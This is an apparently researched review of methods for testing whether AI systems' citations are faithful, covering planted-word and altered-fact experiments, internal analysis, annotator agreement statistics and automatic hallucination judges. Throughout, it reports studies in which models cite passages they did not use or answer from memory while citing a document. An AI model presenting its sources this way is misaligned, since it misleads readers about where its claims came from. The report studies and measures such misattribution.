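The much lower rate for random passages suggests that copied words alone are usually not enough, and that the passage must also be on the right topic. Wallat and colleagues cautiously conclude that post-rationalisation is common. They tested only one model on one set of questions, and they assumed that the extra words didn't change how the model arrived at its answer.

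Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so the 57% may also include cases where it added a citation to the altered passage but kept the one to its original source. That is a milder fault than replacing a good source with a bad one.

### Adding a control

Wallat and colleagues didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same passage without the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan added this control and subtracted it:

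attributable rate = citation rate with planted words − citation rate without planted words

Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than Command R+'s 104 billion. For their main measure, they planted four words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original claim and checked only that sentence's citation. The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original source.

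| Dataset | Claims that moved to the altered passage | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

The control rate here is zero by design. Without the planted words, the prompt is identical to the original, and the model always picks the most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer. For random passages, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2% (17 of 7,625 cases) across all the models they tested.

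The control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage for something else. Suppose an answer about the cement company cites passage 58 for the board committee and passage 31 for the emissions cut. A researcher copies "emissions fell by 12%" into passage 58 and asks again. A loose measure counts any citation of passage 58 in the new answer. But the researcher chose passage 58 because the original answer cited it, so the control rate is already 100% and the planted words can't raise it.

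On Natural Questions, Qwen cited the altered passage in 58 of 69 cases (84%) with the planted words and in all 69 without them, so the attributable rate is −15.9 percentage points. The loose measure therefore can't show whether the planted words attracted a citation, and the 84% isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. Checking only the sentence about emissions avoids this problem. With that stricter measure, Khan and Bhuyan found attributable rates between 10.6% and 19.7%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

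This objection may not undermine the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for such passages. They checked whether the new answer repeated the old statement and cited the altered passage for it, which suggests a stricter count. The objection doesn't apply to their 57%, which concerns passages the model had not cited for anything. Khan and Bhuyan's comparable figure, also on Natural Questions, is 14.0%. The gap probably reflects the different models and the rule of one citation per sentence, so neither figure is a general rate of unfaithful citation.

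Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers had trained them from the same Qwen model. That training rewarded the agents mainly for reaching the right final answer, and it did not detectably improve their citations. Eleven of the twelve comparisons with the original model showed no significant difference. In the other, R-Search did worse than the original model on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%). The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for themselves. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the agents lost no reward in training for citing the wrong passage.

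A citation may also move because the model is following instructions, since the prompt told it to use only the numbered passages and one of them does contain the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. This explanation seems weak in the Joker example, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't name a role or a film. An annotator who read the cartoon summary should reject the new citation as incorrect.

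The example doesn't show that the model answered from memory either. It could have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then chosen a citation by matching words. The planting test is good evidence that matching words can determine a citation, but much weaker evidence about where the answer came from.

### Changing the fact itself

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where the answer came from. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original value, it had relied on memory. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen's 7B model wrote that Apple had released it in 1967. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire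 to 1866, the same model gave the correct date, 1037, but cited two of the passages for it.

The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest tested, which has 14 billion parameters, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. So readers couldn't tell from the presence of a citation whether the model had used the text.

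These rates depend on the details of the test. At first, Abbas and colleagues forgot about titles, so a passage could give a false year in its text while its heading still read "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the 7B model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was also 4.6% when they moved a date by two to five years, but 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably right, so the 4.6% figure is the better guide to ordinary use.

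Memory is probably a smaller problem for company reports than for well-known facts. The 7B model answered from memory in 13.2% of cases when it could produce the value without any passages, and in 2.9% when it couldn't. Few models will have memorised a cement company's emissions, though they are more likely to have memorised general facts about a company like Walmart.

Abbas and colleagues also found that an automatic check of whether the passages supported each claim did not distinguish the two kinds of claim. They argue that any such check must fail, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is convincing for unaltered documents. But in their test the passages contradicted the claims from memory, and a person comparing 1037 with 1866 would notice, so that failure seems to come from the checker they used rather than from this kind of check in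 general.

A third approach is to remove passages instead of editing them. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) did this in *ProvenAI* for a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model cited the expected sources, but one of them had little influence on the output, while seven uncited passages did influence it. This is a single example, and the method sets its cut-off so that about half the passages count as influential regardless of how much they affect the output. Removal can also miss a source that the model used. If the chief executive's letter repeats the 12% figure, deleting passage 31 may not change the answer.

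### What happens inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a sentence that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They copied activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text, from one run into the other. After each change, they measured whether the model was more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

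No single component determined whether the model cited the document. An early layer processed the name "Uganda" in the document, and the result influenced how the model represented the same name in the question. Copying the activation at that word in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both. The model's state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shortcuts such as matching names, and that it can happen in parallel with answering instead of following from it.

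Van Dort and Heuss backed this up by strengthening the components they had found, which restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them, which removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. So these components do affect whether the model cites. The claim about parallel processes is less well supported, because they did not trace how the model produced its answers. Their test may also have encouraged name matching, since the irrelevant sentences were apparently about other subjects. A sentence about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would be a harder test. The main analysis also covers only one small model with one short document at a time.

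Dividing citations into those based on memory and those based on the document may be too simple. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied two Llama models writing long reports from up to 15 documents. Correct citations coincided with stronger activity in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a model that researchers associate with stored knowledge. One explanation is that a model uses what it knows to recognise the right passage. Dassen and colleagues labelled citations by whether the document supported the claim, so their results are about correctness rather than faithfulness. Still, the results are consistent with Wallat and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which requires the document to have some causal effect but allows the model to have already known the information.

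### Is "honesty" the right word?

Ni and colleagues use the language of honesty for content as well as sources. They write that ChatReport usually "honestly conveys information from the report", apparently meaning that its answers stick to the report. In ordinary speech, though, dishonesty involves saying something one believes to be false, and a wrong page number may be accidental. None of these tests shows what a model believes about its sources, or whether it has any beliefs about them.

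"Honest" is also a poor description of what ChatReport's annotators scored. A model that answers from memory and lists a matching passage passes, even though it didn't use the passage. A truthful list can also count as a source error if the content is wrong. For example, the model invented the risk at Assurant by joining passages 174 and 186. Listing exactly those two passages would correctly show where the words came from, but it would still be marked as a source error.

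Whether a citation chosen after the answer was written is misleading depends partly on the instructions. ChatReport's prompt called for the source numbers that "were referenced in your answer". A list of supporting passages arguably satisfies that, however the model found them. Van Dort and Heuss used a stricter prompt: "Never cite information you didn't get from the document." A model that cites a document for a fact it remembered breaks that rule.

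Abbas and colleagues use the term "provenance honesty" for the share of claims whose origin a system presents truthfully. This is closer to the everyday meaning of honesty, but it still measures outcomes rather than intentions. The smallest Qwen model scores best, at 98.8%, perhaps because it has memorised so few facts. When altered passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the 14B model's answer repeated the date with a warning that it might be an error. About a quarter of the model's answers included such objections, but the measure treats them the same as answers that repeat a false date without comment.

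"Correctness" is a better name for what annotators can check, and "faithfulness" for what the tests with altered documents try to measure. Calling an error a failure of "honesty" would require evidence that the model had information about where its answer came from and reported something else.

### When correctness is enough

A reader who only wants to verify a claim doesn't need a faithful citation. If an investor opens passage 31 and finds the 12% cut, the report supports the claim, whether the model read the figure there or remembered it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement, even if the model never processed it, and contributive if it influenced the model that wrote the statement. The paper mostly covers training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) applies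 the same distinction to text in the prompt.

A fact the model remembered isn't a hallucination if the supplied report supports it. This is a good reason to score answers from the report on correctness alone.

The argument is weaker when readers can't easily check the source or don't bother to. Wallat and colleagues give the examples of law and medicine, where it can take expertise to judge whether a document supports a claim, and people may trust a citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. Dassen and colleagues illustrate this by citing Shakespeare's *Sonnets* in their introduction for a claim about readers' trust in citations, then admitting only at the end that the reference is false.

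Faithfulness also matters for predicting how a system will handle the next document. Suppose the cement company corrects its accounts, and its new report gives the emissions cut as 9% instead of 12%. A model that relies on memory might repeat the old figure and cite the page with the new one. An annotator would catch this, but the model's good scores on earlier reports, where its memory and the document agreed, would not have revealed the problem. A developer can look for it in advance by making small, plausible changes to some figures in a test report and checking whether the answers change too.

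## How far annotators agree and how disputes are settled

Whether a report supports an answer is partly a matter of judgement, so two careful annotators can label the same answer differently. In a good study, at least two people label each answer, or a sample of the answers, and the researchers publish how often they agreed. The researchers also need a way to choose the final label when annotators disagree, which is called adjudication. In the ChatReport study, adjudication probably decided about a third of the labels for GPT-4's answers.

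### Cohen's kappa and ChatReport's disputes

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers that both annotators gave the same label. Artstein points out that some of this agreement happens by chance, and that chance agreement can be very high when annotators are looking for something rare. Two annotators who each passed a random 95% of answers without reading them would still agree about 90% of the time.

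Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the raw agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. If one annotator passes a share *p* of the answers and the other passes a share *q*, then *C* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The first term is the chance that both pass an answer, and the second is the chance that both fail it. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

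Ni and colleagues report kappas of 0.54 for ChatGPT's answers and 0.21 for GPT-4's, but not the raw agreement or the number of disputes. Both can be estimated by assuming that each annotator passed the same share of answers as the final count, which for ChatGPT is 92 of 110, or 83.6%. Chance agreement is then 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726, and raw agreement is 0.726 + 0.54 × (1 − 0.726) = 0.874.

| Estimate | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
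|---|---|---|
| Both annotators passed the answer | 77% | 52% |
| One passed it and one failed it | 13% | 34% |
| Both failed it | 10% | 14% |
| Raw agreement | 87% | 66% |
| Answers the third annotator decided | 14 of 110 | 37 of 110 |

If Ni and colleagues had used no third annotator and had counted an answer as wrong whenever either annotator failed it, about 77% of ChatGPT's answers and 52% of GPT-4's would have passed on content. If they had required both annotators to fail it, about 90% and 86% would have passed. ChatGPT leads under both rules, but by 25 points under the first and only 4 under the second. Its published lead of 14.5 points therefore depends a good deal on how the third annotator voted on the disputed answers.

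These estimates would change if the third annotator leaned one way. If the two annotators were equally strict, the published figures imply about 10 disputes over ChatGPT's answers if the third annotator failed every disputed answer, and about 19 if they passed every one. For GPT-4, the range is 27 to 43. A bigger uncertainty is that Ni and colleagues don't say whether they calculated kappa from the content labels, the source labels or both. The estimates hold only if they used the content labels alone.

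### Does 0.54 mean that errors are easy to spot?

Ni and colleagues call 0.54 "moderate" agreement and take it as a sign that mismatches between ChatGPT's answers and their references are easy to identify. The label comes from a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair and 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary.

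The agreement figure also gives only weak support to the claim that the errors were easy to identify. On the estimates above, when one annotator failed a ChatGPT answer, the other failed it too in only about 62% of cases. For GPT-4's answers, the rate was about 45%. Both rates are well above what chance would give (16% and 31%), so the annotators were clearly responding to something real, but two experts would have agreed more often if the errors had been easy to spot.

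Some of those disputes may have been over what counts as an error. Two annotators can both notice that an answer says "every quarter" where the report says "four times a year", and disagree about whether to mark it. Kappa doesn't distinguish these disagreements from cases where only one annotator noticed an error. It also can't detect errors that both annotators missed, since those count as agreement.

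The comparison between the two models is slightly better supported. With 110 answers, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals for agreement of roughly 0.31 to 0.77 for ChatGPT and 0.00 to 0.42 for GPT-4. The intervals overlap, and they should be wider because the answers come from only ten reports. Annotators probably found GPT-4's answers harder to agree on, but the gap could be considerably smaller in a second set of reports.

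### Why kappa falls as errors become rare

Kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on how well the annotators agree. Throughout this table, two annotators agree on 92 of 100 answers, and only the share of answers that each passes changes.

| Share each annotator passes | Chance agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Answers both failed, out of those either failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 46 of 54 |
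| 80% | 68% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 16 of 24 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.56 | 0.90 | 6 of 14 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1 of 9 |

When nearly every answer is clean, chance alone produces agreement of about 90%, which leaves little room to do better, so each dispute lowers kappa a lot. As models improve and make fewer errors, annotators who are just as careful as before will tend to get lower kappas.

AC1, a measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, it sets *C* to 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average share of answers that the annotators pass. *C* never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks as the split between the labels becomes more uneven. In the last row of the table, *C* is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91.

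Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) give a real example in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators chose "individual" 53, 57 and 51 times. Raw agreement was 0.842 and AC1 was 0.881, but kappa was 0.042, which on its face means almost no agreement. Zec and colleagues conclude that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

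That goes too far for hallucination labels, as another example from Zec and colleagues suggests. Their evaluators also sorted the trials by design, with a kappa of 0.230 and an AC1 of 0.781. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one, so they tended to pick the usual one. That tendency produced a high AC1, and the same would happen with annotators who pass almost every answer because the errors are hard to see. In the last row of the table above, the annotators failed nine answers between them but agreed on only one of those nine. The kappa of 0.16 is more useful than the AC1 of 0.91 for judging whether they can recognise a hallucination.

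AC1 and kappa also need separate scales. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, AC1 values can't be compared with kappa values, and Landis and Koch's bands for interpreting kappa don't apply to AC1.

In ChatReport, annotators found more errors in GPT-4's answers than in ChatGPT's, which should have raised kappa for GPT-4, so the rarity of errors doesn't explain its low value. On the same assumptions as before, AC1 would be about 0.83 for ChatGPT and 0.41 for GPT-4, a wider gap than with kappa.

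The best solution is to publish how many answers both annotators passed, how many both failed, and how many each failed alone. Readers can use these four counts to calculate raw agreement, kappa and AC1, and to see how often annotators agreed about errors in particular. A study should report the counts separately for content and sources, using the labels from before adjudication, and add how many disputes ended each way. If there are more than two labels, such as supported, contradicted and not stated, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* advises checking each category separately, since the overall figure can hide a problem with one of them.

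### Ways of settling a dispute

In ChatReport, a third annotator decided only the answers on which the first two disagreed. Rashkin and colleagues instead took the majority verdict of five people. If the third annotator reads each disputed answer afresh and judges it as the first two did, ChatReport's method gives the same result as a majority vote of three with less work, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree.

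When an expert reviews every flag, by contrast, annotators search for errors, and an answer goes to the expert if even one of them reports a problem. The next table gives the share of real errors that would be in the final count if annotators found errors independently and the expert always judged correctly.

| Chance that one annotator finds an error | Two annotators must both find it | Tie-breaker or majority of three | Expert reviews every flag from two annotators |
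|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% | 36% |

Majority voting catches more errors than a single annotator only if each annotator finds more than half of them. If each annotator finds 20% of the errors, a majority vote of three would catch about 10%, and a majority vote of five about 6%.

Voting is good at removing false alarms, however. If each annotator wrongly fails 5% of the clean answers, a majority vote of three wrongly fails fewer than 1% of them. If two annotators check each answer and every flag counts without review, almost 10% wrongly fail. The right method therefore depends on whether annotators mostly miss errors or flag errors that aren't there. Missed errors seem the greater danger in long documents, because finding a contradiction on page 61 takes more effort than accepting a plausible sentence.

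A tie-breaker can also read the first annotator's reason for failing the answer before deciding. Ni and colleagues don't say whether theirs did. This could noticeably change GPT-4's score, because some of its errors, such as the wrong committee at Walmart, are easy to miss until someone points them out.

Some pairs of annotators settle disputes by discussion. This suits questions about a supplied document, because one annotator can often resolve the dispute by showing the other the relevant passage. If they disagree about how much inference to allow, they can agree on a rule, but they then need to apply it to the answers they have already labelled. The more senior or more stubborn annotator may win, however, and the final labels don't show how uncertain each one was unless researchers keep the original verdicts.

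### Errors that every reader misses

A third annotator can't correct an error that the first two both missed, because there is no dispute to settle. Cecil and Freedman tried to find out how many errors are missed this way. Their 20 annotators checked chatbots' medical answers one section at a time, usually a line or a paragraph. Pairs of these first-pass annotators agreed on 85% of the labels, but Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was only 0.15. Everyone saw a factual claim in 1,741 sections, but all the annotators reported an error in only six of them.

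Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors in the same sections and sent 834 sections for adjudication. The first-pass annotators had disagreed about 402 of these, and GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389. Most of the rest came from answers with planted errors that nobody had reported. General practitioners confirmed an error in 692 of the 834 sections. A separate group of professional-style fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, confirmed one in 596.

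With the confirmed errors as the answer key, the first-pass annotators had missed most of them:

| First-pass annotators | Errors found, by the practitioners' key | Flags confirmed, by the practitioners' key | Errors found, by the fact-checkers' key | Flags confirmed, by the fact-checkers' key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% | 35% | 75% |
| Students in medical training | 22% | 89% | 23% | 80% |
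| Medical experts | 12% | 80% | 11% | 65% |

These percentages are averages over individual judgements, not the share each group found as a whole. One medical expert working alone would find roughly 12% of the errors, and the eight experts together found more. Across all 20 annotators, the average was 21%, measured against the practitioners' key. Two such annotators working independently would both miss about 62% of the errors.

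21% is probably too low as a measure of carelessness. Cecil and Freedman had told the first-pass annotators that verifying references was not part of the task, but told the practitioners to count references to non-existent publications as minor errors. About a fifth of the sections where the practitioners confirmed an error had comments about citations. The practitioners reported an error in 65% of cases before reading the earlier reviewers' comments, including GPT-5's, and in another 20% afterwards. Persuasive but mistaken comments could have swayed some of those later verdicts.

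The adjudicators were not very consistent either. Two practitioners judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, two fact-checkers 67%, and a practitioner and a fact-checker 73%. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat adjudication as another perspective rather than the final truth. However, their key can't include errors that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 noticed, so in that respect even 21% may be generous.

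The basic finding probably holds despite these objections. Cecil and Freedman ran a smaller check on MedExpert, a collection of medical answers that other researchers had annotated. Practitioners confirmed an error in 51 of 65 sections that the original annotators had passed but GPT-5 had flagged. Some of these errors were outside MedExpert's scope because its rules focused on clinical harm, but others seemed potentially harmful, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after a medical test in pregnancy.

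It is unclear how much of this applies to ChatReport, whose annotators had a particular report to check. ChatReport's agreement figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors both annotators missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. On the earlier assumptions, both annotators failed about 11 of the 18 ChatGPT answers finally counted as content errors, and only one annotator failed each of the other 7. Each annotator therefore found an average of about 14.5 of the 18. Of the errors one annotator found, the other found 11 out of 14.5, or 76%. If each found 76% of all the errors, there were about 19, one more than the final count. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 40 errors instead of 34, which would lower its content rate from 69% to 64%.

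These figures are closer to minimums than to best estimates. The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find, but both readers tend to miss the subtle ones. Still, annotators who each found only a fifth of the errors would be unlikely to reach a kappa of 0.54 unless they found the same fifth. For this reason, ChatGPT's content rate is probably a little too high, and GPT-4's is probably too high by rather more. Rates based on two readers generally err in this direction when the readers miss more errors than they think.

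### Answer keys and paired texts

Annotators agree far more often when they have something definite to compare an answer with. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for programs that detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. Part of its data comes from HalluScore, a larger collection of 14,059 answers from 17 models to 827 questions. Two annotators labelled the whole collection using verified answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.940 to 0.977, depending on the model.

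One sample question is about the year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model answered 1945, which looks reasonable. According to the verified answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus, so an annotator can see immediately that the model accepted a false premise. Without the verified answer, the annotator would have to think to check the university as well as the year.

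The high kappas therefore reflect the set-up more than the annotators' skill. Whoever wrote and verified the key had already made most of the difficult judgements. The dataset's designers had also kept the questions that consistently caused hallucinations, so errors were common enough not to depress kappa. A key makes high agreement much easier to reach, although the two students who checked HalluHard's judge agreed on 92.5% of content labels without one.

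A study of company reports could borrow the idea. ChatReport used the same eleven questions for each report, so an expert could have read each of the ten reports once and listed the relevant facts, with passage numbers, under every question. Annotators could then have used the list to check both models' answers and any later model's, especially claims that a report lacks something. No list could cover every statement a model might make, so annotators would still have to search the report for anything that wasn't on it. They would also have to avoid marking a true statement wrong just because the expert had left it out.

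*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect hallucinations in summaries of novels, with source texts of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Two language-processing researchers checked 204 of the summaries, with no time limit, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreement on whether a summary contained a hallucination was high, at 0.902, apparently measured as a kappa.

They saw the summaries in pairs, one with hallucinations and one without. In a faithful summary of part of *Sense and Sensibility*, for example, Fanny persuades her husband to give his sisters nothing, and Elinor becomes attached to Edward Ferrars. In the hallucinated version, Fanny persuades him to provide for them generously, and Elinor becomes attached to Robert Ferrars. The differences between the two versions show a reader where to look. Without the faithful version, the reader would have to check every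 detail against the novel, just as an annotator with a single answer about a company report has to check every detail against the report.

The test set is also half hallucinated and half clean. In a balanced set, a kappa of 0.902 corresponds to raw agreement of about 95%. If each annotator had judged 95% of the summaries clean, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of just under 0.5. *LongNovel*'s figure is therefore good evidence that its labels are sound, but it doesn't show that people can reliably find rare hallucinations in a long text. Agreement was lowest for events in the wrong order, at 0.820, and perfect for wrong numbers. This is plausible because checking the order of events means finding at least two places in the book. Each category had between 14 and 48 cases, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

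### Who should do the labelling

Cecil and Freedman's medical experts found fewer errors than the students or the AI researchers did. This may be partly due to chance, since the groups labelled different samples. Another plausible reason is that the students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the experts could choose whether to look things up and may have relied on what they already knew. Relying on prior knowledge would be an even bigger problem when checking answers against a report. A climate specialist who knows that most large insurers model flood risk could easily approve a statement that a particular insurer does so, without noticing that its report never mentions it.

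Subject knowledge is more useful for settling disputes, particularly about whether two technical terms mean the same thing. For HalluTruthQA, which supplied the rest of the data for the Arabic competition, two trained research assistants reviewed every item and returned the unclear or disputed ones to an expert in the field. This division of labour seems sensible for long reports too, since most of the work is patient reading and specialists are expensive. Cecil and Freedman paid their practitioners $130 an hour and the fact-checkers about $30.

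Annotators should also not know which model wrote an answer, though ChatReport's annotators may have known. Ni and colleagues hadn't expected ChatGPT to do better than GPT-4, so their expectations probably didn't produce that result. But the two models' results are dated eight days apart, and the annotators may have labelled them in separate batches. If they became stricter between batches, as people often do after seeing a few subtle errors, the change would look like a difference between the models. Shuffling both models' answers together prevents this, even if annotators can sometimes recognise GPT-4 by its style.

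The person who settles disputes needs such precautions most. At ChatReport, one of the system's builders settled them, deciding perhaps 51 of the 220 labels. Nearly all of these were close calls, where a slight wish for the system to do well could matter most. An adjudicator can read the reasons for a flag without knowing which model was used or who cast which vote. Cecil and Freedman's practitioners recorded one verdict before reading the comments and, if they had not already found an error, another afterwards, so readers can see how much the comments changed their verdicts.

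Annotators who built the system know the rules and will put up with tedious work. But they have also discussed the same examples for months, so high agreement between them may reflect shared assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators, for instance, agreed with each other more than with the researchers who had trained them. Ni and colleagues released their data, so outsiders could check for this by relabelling the 220 answers in random order, without seeing the models' names or the original labels.

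## Extending human labels with automatic measurement

Labeling answers by hand is slow, so people rarely label more than a few hundred or a few thousand. As errors become rarer, detecting differences between models takes larger samples. If one model makes a content error in 2% of its answers and another in 3%, a study would need about 3,800 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The students who checked HalluHard's judge needed about five minutes per claim. At that pace, with ten claims per answer, one annotator would need more than 3,000 hours to label one model's answers.

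Researchers often get round this by labelling only answers that are likely to contain errors. In *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization*, Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi (2026) found few hallucinations in a first look at models' news summaries, so they had GPT-4o pick out suspicious ones and annotated 390 summaries chosen this way. Such a set is useful for testing programs that detect hallucinations, but, as Tanaka and colleagues point out, it can't show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. To estimate that rate for many answers, researchers either label the answers with a program or write documents whose facts they already know.

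### Human labels for long inputs

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIVIA+, the largest recent set of hand-labeled answers from long inputs. It contains 3,224 answers by three models. The source texts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000, which is probably shorter than a typical 70-page sustainability report.

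Even after two rounds of training, the 18 annotators were right only about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long texts caused the errors. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, and disputes went to two more people and then, if necessary, another two. For the rest, the researchers dropped several of the weakest annotators and used three people per answer. An answer counted as hallucinated if the majority found any sentence in it that the source contradicted or didn't mention.

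By this count, 35% of the answers contained a hallucination. That isn't a natural rate either, because the researchers kept only questions where one model's answer shared very few words with the expected one.

### What an automatic judge does

An automatic judge usually works in three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into claims.
2. A search program finds the passages of the document most relevant to each claim.
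3. A model reads the claim and the passages, and decides whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open.

Each step can fail. Careless splitting can lose who did what, and the search can miss the right page.

Researchers test an automatic judge on answers that people have already labelled. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean answers it passes. On TRIVIA+, a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a sensitivity of 82% and a calculated specificity of about 71%. It would therefore have given a hallucination rate of about 47%, compared with 35% from the human labels.

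The judge also did worse on long texts, with an F1 score of 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 for those over 5,000. F1 also falls when hallucinations are rarer, which could explain part of this drop, but all six detectors that Chen and colleagues compared this way scored lower on longer sources.

Automatic judges look much better than they are when they are tested on errors that a model wrote on request or graded against another model's labels. A detector trained to find hallucinations had an F1 of 0.996 on a set of requested errors but only 0.663 on the natural errors in TRIVIA+. A judge with a few worked examples in its prompt agreed with a language model's labels 93% of the time but with the human labels only 74% of the time, because the two models made many of the same mistakes.

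### An audit of 606 flags

Few studies check every claim that an automatic judge flags, but Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did so in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. The judge, a smaller model called GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each general medical claim with five passages from European guidelines. The researchers ran everything three times with four ways of retrieving the passages, and the judge flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines.

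| Finding of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline (a hallucination) | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the judge was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The share of hallucinations depends on how hallucination is defined. If GPT-5.4 had received the guidelines and had to answer from them, the last two groups would also count as content errors, because the supplied text doesn't support them. In that case, 61% of the judge's flags would have been correct.

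The 235 errors attributed to the judge are less certain than the 284 hallucinations, because a clinician confirmed every hallucination but apparently did not review the judge errors. When the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-5.4 as a second judge, it also rejected 113 of the 235 claims. Either both judges made the same mistake or the auditors were sometimes wrong. If the auditors were wrong about all 113, hallucinations would make up 66% of the flags.

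The same claim often drew several flags, so the 284 flags cover only 59 distinct errors.

| Type of error | Distinct claims |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a threshold or dose | 25 |
| Wrong strength or direction, such as "should be considered" turned into "is recommended" | 14 |
| Wrong grade for a recommendation or its evidence | 8 |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 |
| Reference to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the content | 6 |

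Most of these are small distortions of real guidance, similar to an answer presenting a company's plan as a commitment. The six wrong references are source errors, and the audit counts them together with the content errors.

To estimate how many errors the judge had missed, the clinician reviewed 100 claims the judge had accepted, without seeing any model's verdict, and found five wrong. One answer gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues adjusted for how they had chosen the 100 claims and estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. On that estimate, the judge caught about 39% of the errors, though the figure could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

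Masimov and colleagues warn that trusting the judge would roughly double the number of hallucinations detected. That is true of the individual flags, but the judge's overall rate was close to the estimated true rate, at about 4.1% of the claims it either flagged or accepted, compared with about 4.9%. Its false alarms and missed errors nearly cancelled out by luck, which doesn't help anyone who acts on single flags. When the system rewrote flagged claims, it introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that remained in the final answers.

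### The judge's definition of a hallucination

A judge can also disagree with people because it applies a different definition of hallucination. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) labelled 900 answers by three small models to general-knowledge questions, each of which came with a short reference answer. The human labels were based on whether the answer was factually true, so a correct detail that wasn't in the reference didn't count as a hallucination. The researchers gave seven automatic judges two main prompts. One defined a hallucination as anything the reference didn't support, and the other included only contradictions and false details.

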